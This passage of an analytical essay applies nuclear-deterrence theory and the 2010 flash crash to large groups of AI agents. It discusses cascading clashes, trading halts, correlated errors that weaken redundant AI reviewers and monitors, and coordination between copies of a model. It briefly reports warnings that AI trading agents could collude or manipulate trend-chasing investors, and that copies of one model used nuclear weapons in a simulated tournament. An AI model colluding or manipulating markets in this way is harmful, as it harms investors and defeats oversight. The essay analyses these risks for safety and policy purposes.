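In a fully connected group of 1,000 agents, a clash between two can draw in any of the other 998. If each has a 0.05% chance of being drawn in, R, the average number drawn in, is about 0.5 and the trouble soon dies out. At 0.15%, R is about 1.5 and the trouble may spread through much of the group. Among nine states, the same 0.15% chance would give an R of about 0.01. A small change in how strongly agents affect one another can therefore take a large group from harmless squabbles to a general breakdown, possibly without any of them noticing the change.

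### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Financial markets already connect thousands of automated traders, because each sale can move a price that all of them watch. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by nearly 1,000 points within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The trading programs of the time were much simpler than today's AI agents.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, published a joint report on the crash. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, quote its account at length. The main events, in New York time, were:

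- **2:32 p.m.** A mutual fund company started selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures contracts that follow the S&P 500 index of large American companies. An automated program aimed to make its sales equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price and however little time the sale took.
- **2:32 to 2:45 p.m.** High-frequency traders, whose computers trade very rapidly, were among the first buyers. Other traders bought E-minis and sold shares at the same time, which carried the fall into the stock market. The fund's program sold about 35,000 contracts.
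- **2:45:28 p.m.** Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers automatically paused E-mini trading for five seconds.
- **2:45:33 p.m.** Trading resumed. E-mini prices steadied and soon began to rise.
- **2:40 to 3:00 p.m.** In more than 300 individual shares and funds, over 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40.
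- **3:08 p.m.** The E-mini was nearly back to its price before the fall.

The fund's rule made the selling worse because it tied sales to trading volume. High volume usually means there are plenty of buyers, but volume also rises in a panic. If it doubled, the program would try to sell twice as fast. The firms that normally act as intermediaries between buyers and sellers could not absorb so much. Kirilenko and colleagues found that these firms' combined holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the fund wanted to sell.

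They also found that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices collapsed. Like Sagan's military crews, these traders followed their usual routine in conditions it did not suit. Perrow's theory also fits the crash well, because the crash grew out of ordinary programs affecting one another faster than anyone could work out what was happening. Someone at the fund could have stopped its program within thirteen minutes, but regulators needed months to determine why prices had fallen across the market.

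Waltz's answer to false alarms was patience, but traders who wait in fast markets can lose money. In the three days before the crash, when high-frequency traders bought more than they sold in one second, prices tended to rise in the next. This fits the theory that slightly faster traders profit from slower traders' outdated offers. An agent in such a market has a reason to act first, as a state with vulnerable missiles does.

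### What trading halts suggest for AI agents

The five-second pause began automatically. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades took place, and an auction then set a new starting price. Nobody can be sure that the pause caused the recovery, though the timing suggests it helped. The pause also removed the penalty for waiting, because everyone had to wait at the same time.

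A pause on only one exchange worked less well. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in Procter & Gamble at 2:45:52, and the share price reached its low 83 seconds later. CME Group, the Chicago exchange's parent company, reports that orders went to other trading venues, where there may have been fewer buyers. The slowdown may therefore have added to the fall.

The regulators then tightened the rules in stages:

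1. In June 2010, the SEC approved a pause in any S&P 500 stock whose price moved 10% or more within five minutes, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Approves Stock Circuit Breaker Rules After May 6 Market Collapse* (2010). The SEC explained that a pause in one stock would now bind every American stock market, as well as the markets in options and futures on that stock.
2. A single erroneous trade could trigger such a pause. Cooley's *SEC Approves Two Pilot Programs to Address Market Volatility* describes the replacement, called limit up-limit down, which keeps trades within a band of prices. If trading can't take place within the band for more than 15 seconds, a five-minute pause follows. The SEC approved this plan on 31 May 2012, as Nazareth, Citera and colleagues (2012) report.
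3. Rules for halting the whole market had existed since 1988, but the flash crash did not trigger them. The SEC lowered the smallest fall that would do so from 10% to 7%, and shortened most halts to 15 minutes (WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules*).

Similar rules could limit a chain of clashes between AI agents. A platform where agents trade could monitor for a sudden rise in frozen accounts or cancelled contracts, and then block all hard-to-reverse actions for five minutes. The platform could do this without finding out which agent started the trouble or why, which is a great advantage when accidents are hard to tell from attacks. The halt would have to cover every platform the agents could move to, or they would continue the dispute on another one.

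AI agents will often be harder to halt than traders. Everyone can see a share's price, but no single number shows when agents working on software or contracts are in trouble. Exchanges can cancel bad trades afterwards, whereas nobody can recover a deleted file without a backup. Agents that expect a halt can also race to act before it begins.

In June 2026, Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England similarly warned in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) that AI agents that react alike to the same events could amplify market swings. Trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but she thought this could change quickly. The Bank is running simulations to learn which features of agents make them herd. It may also examine whether markets need something like circuit breakers or kill switches for faulty AI models. Breeden thought it unrealistic to expect a person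 to approve everything an agent does.

### When the copies fail together

The calculation about 1,000 agents assumed that each pair makes mistakes independently, but agents built from one model may make the same mistake at the same moment. Suppose all the mistaken escalations come from a shared fault that sets off 500 at once about every 1,000 days. The average is still one every two days, but the escalations now come together on rare, disastrous days. A court or platform that can settle one dispute every two days couldn't keep up with 500 at once.

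Shared faults also weaken safety checks. Suppose three AI reviewers examine each payment, and each misses 1% of the fraudulent ones. If their failures are independent, all three will miss one fraudulent payment in a million. If a tenth of each reviewer's failures come from a cause they all share, all three will miss about one in a thousand. This is a common-mode failure, like the one Sagan found at Thule. Adding more reviewers hardly helps, because the shared cause makes them fail too.

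Research suggests that language models often share mistakes, even when different companies built them. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared over 350 models. In one set of 71 models answering 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company matched more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they had different designs.

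Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms hiring for the same job, each using a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, because the firms' models tended to reject the same people. If the firms had chosen independently, the figure would have been 0.75^20, or about 0.3%.

Some wrong answers are simply tempting, so a match doesn't prove that two models share a fault in their training. For a safety check, though, the reason matters less than whether the reviewers fail together. Several studies from 2026 measure how much a group gains from having more members:

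- *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Majority voting brought less than half the gain in reliability that independent failures would have allowed. Programs from the same model failed together more than programs from different models, and changing the prompt made almost no difference.
- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model knew the answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often buried it.
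- *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested how well models work out what their teammates believe or intend. The difficulty of particular teammates was enough to make joint errors 3.8 to 11.2 times as common as independence would predict. Mixing models removed the errors peculiar to one model but could not make a difficult teammate easier to read.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.59 between the errors of different small models making rough numerical estimates. With a correlation of ρ, averaging N estimates is worth about as much as averaging

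N/(1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. Thirty estimates from different models are therefore worth only about 1.65 independent estimates. Two estimates from the same model correlate at about 0.91, so by the same formula thirty of them are worth about 1.1. Errors in the answer key might explain part of the correlation, and larger models might do better, though Kim's results give little reason to expect it.

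A company that buys its reviewers from three suppliers therefore gets some protection, but less than it might think. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends measuring how often the particular models fail together instead of counting suppliers. These findings support Sagan's doubts about redundancy. They also raise a problem for Waltz's argument that did not arise with nuclear states, since a trick that makes one agent underestimate how much it would lose in a fight may work on every copy.

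### Can copies understand one another better?

Similarity could also make conflict less likely, because an agent facing a copy of itself may be able to predict the copy's actions by considering what it would do in the same position.

Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, tested this with thirteen models. They had each model play single rounds of simple games against a copy of itself, with no messages and no memory of earlier games, and told it in the prompt that the other player ran the same model. They compared the results with a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice. On their scale, 0 is the equilibrium with the lowest joint payoff, 1 is the best joint outcome and −1 is the worst.

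Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1 in five of the seven types of game. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in four, but 0.47 to 0.60 in the other three, including the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. Both models also scored well in Chicken, where most of the smaller models scored close to zero.

The smaller models had more trouble when the players needed to make different choices, and several scored below −0.5 in a game that rewarded doing so. Two copies that reason identically tend to make the same choice. The models also did worse in groups, with nearly all scores falling below the equilibrium in games with four to six players and three possible actions. Only the smaller models played these team games, because testing the other two would have cost too much, so stronger models might do better.

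Sinishaw and colleagues do not report a comparison in which the models played without knowing whom they faced, so some of the success may come from a general habit of cooperating. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) found that language models often match or outperform people at coordinating without communication, by settling on an option that stands out. They did less well where the obvious choice depended on subtle cultural knowledge.

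Outside a simple game, two copies of a model may also have different information and orders. The steel companies' agents could run on the same model and still disagree about who would win in arbitration, because each has seen only its own company's records. In Payne's tournament, two copies of GPT-5.2 avoided using nuclear weapons, but two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did not.

Agents that are at peace with each other may still coordinate in ways that harm other people. Jakubowski (2026) reports in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, warned that trading agents could collude. *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (Knowledge at Wharton, 2026) describes research showing that well-informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate investors who chase price trends.

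### Which of Waltz's conditions survive?

The table lists Waltz's conditions for peace alongside each way AI agents differ from nuclear states. Its judgments are inferences from the evidence above.

| Difference | Few actors | Slow spread | Clear and severe costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many agents | Fails, unless each deals with only a few others | Survives if owners add agents gradually | Weakened, because most clashes are cheap and a chain is hard to foresee |
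| Fast agents | Survives | Survives only if people have time to learn between releases | Survives only if the agent's rules already include the costs |
| Copies of a few models | Partly survives, since there are few models to understand | Fails if an update reaches every copy at once | Depends on whether the shared model judges costs correctly |

Slow spread gives people time to adjust, but a developer can update a million copies of an agent overnight. The developer could instead release the update to a few users first and watch what happens. This is easier than slowing the spread of nuclear weapons because one company controls the release, though competition gives that company a reason to hurry.

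The hardest condition to keep is that decision-makers recognize what they could lose. A ruler who had overlooked the danger to a city could still notice it during a crisis and stop. The fund's program in 2010 could not, because its rule did not include price and no change in price could slow it down. A modern AI agent can consider things its instructions don't mention, but at high speed it has to do so without anyone checking its judgment, and its copies may all be making the same mistake.
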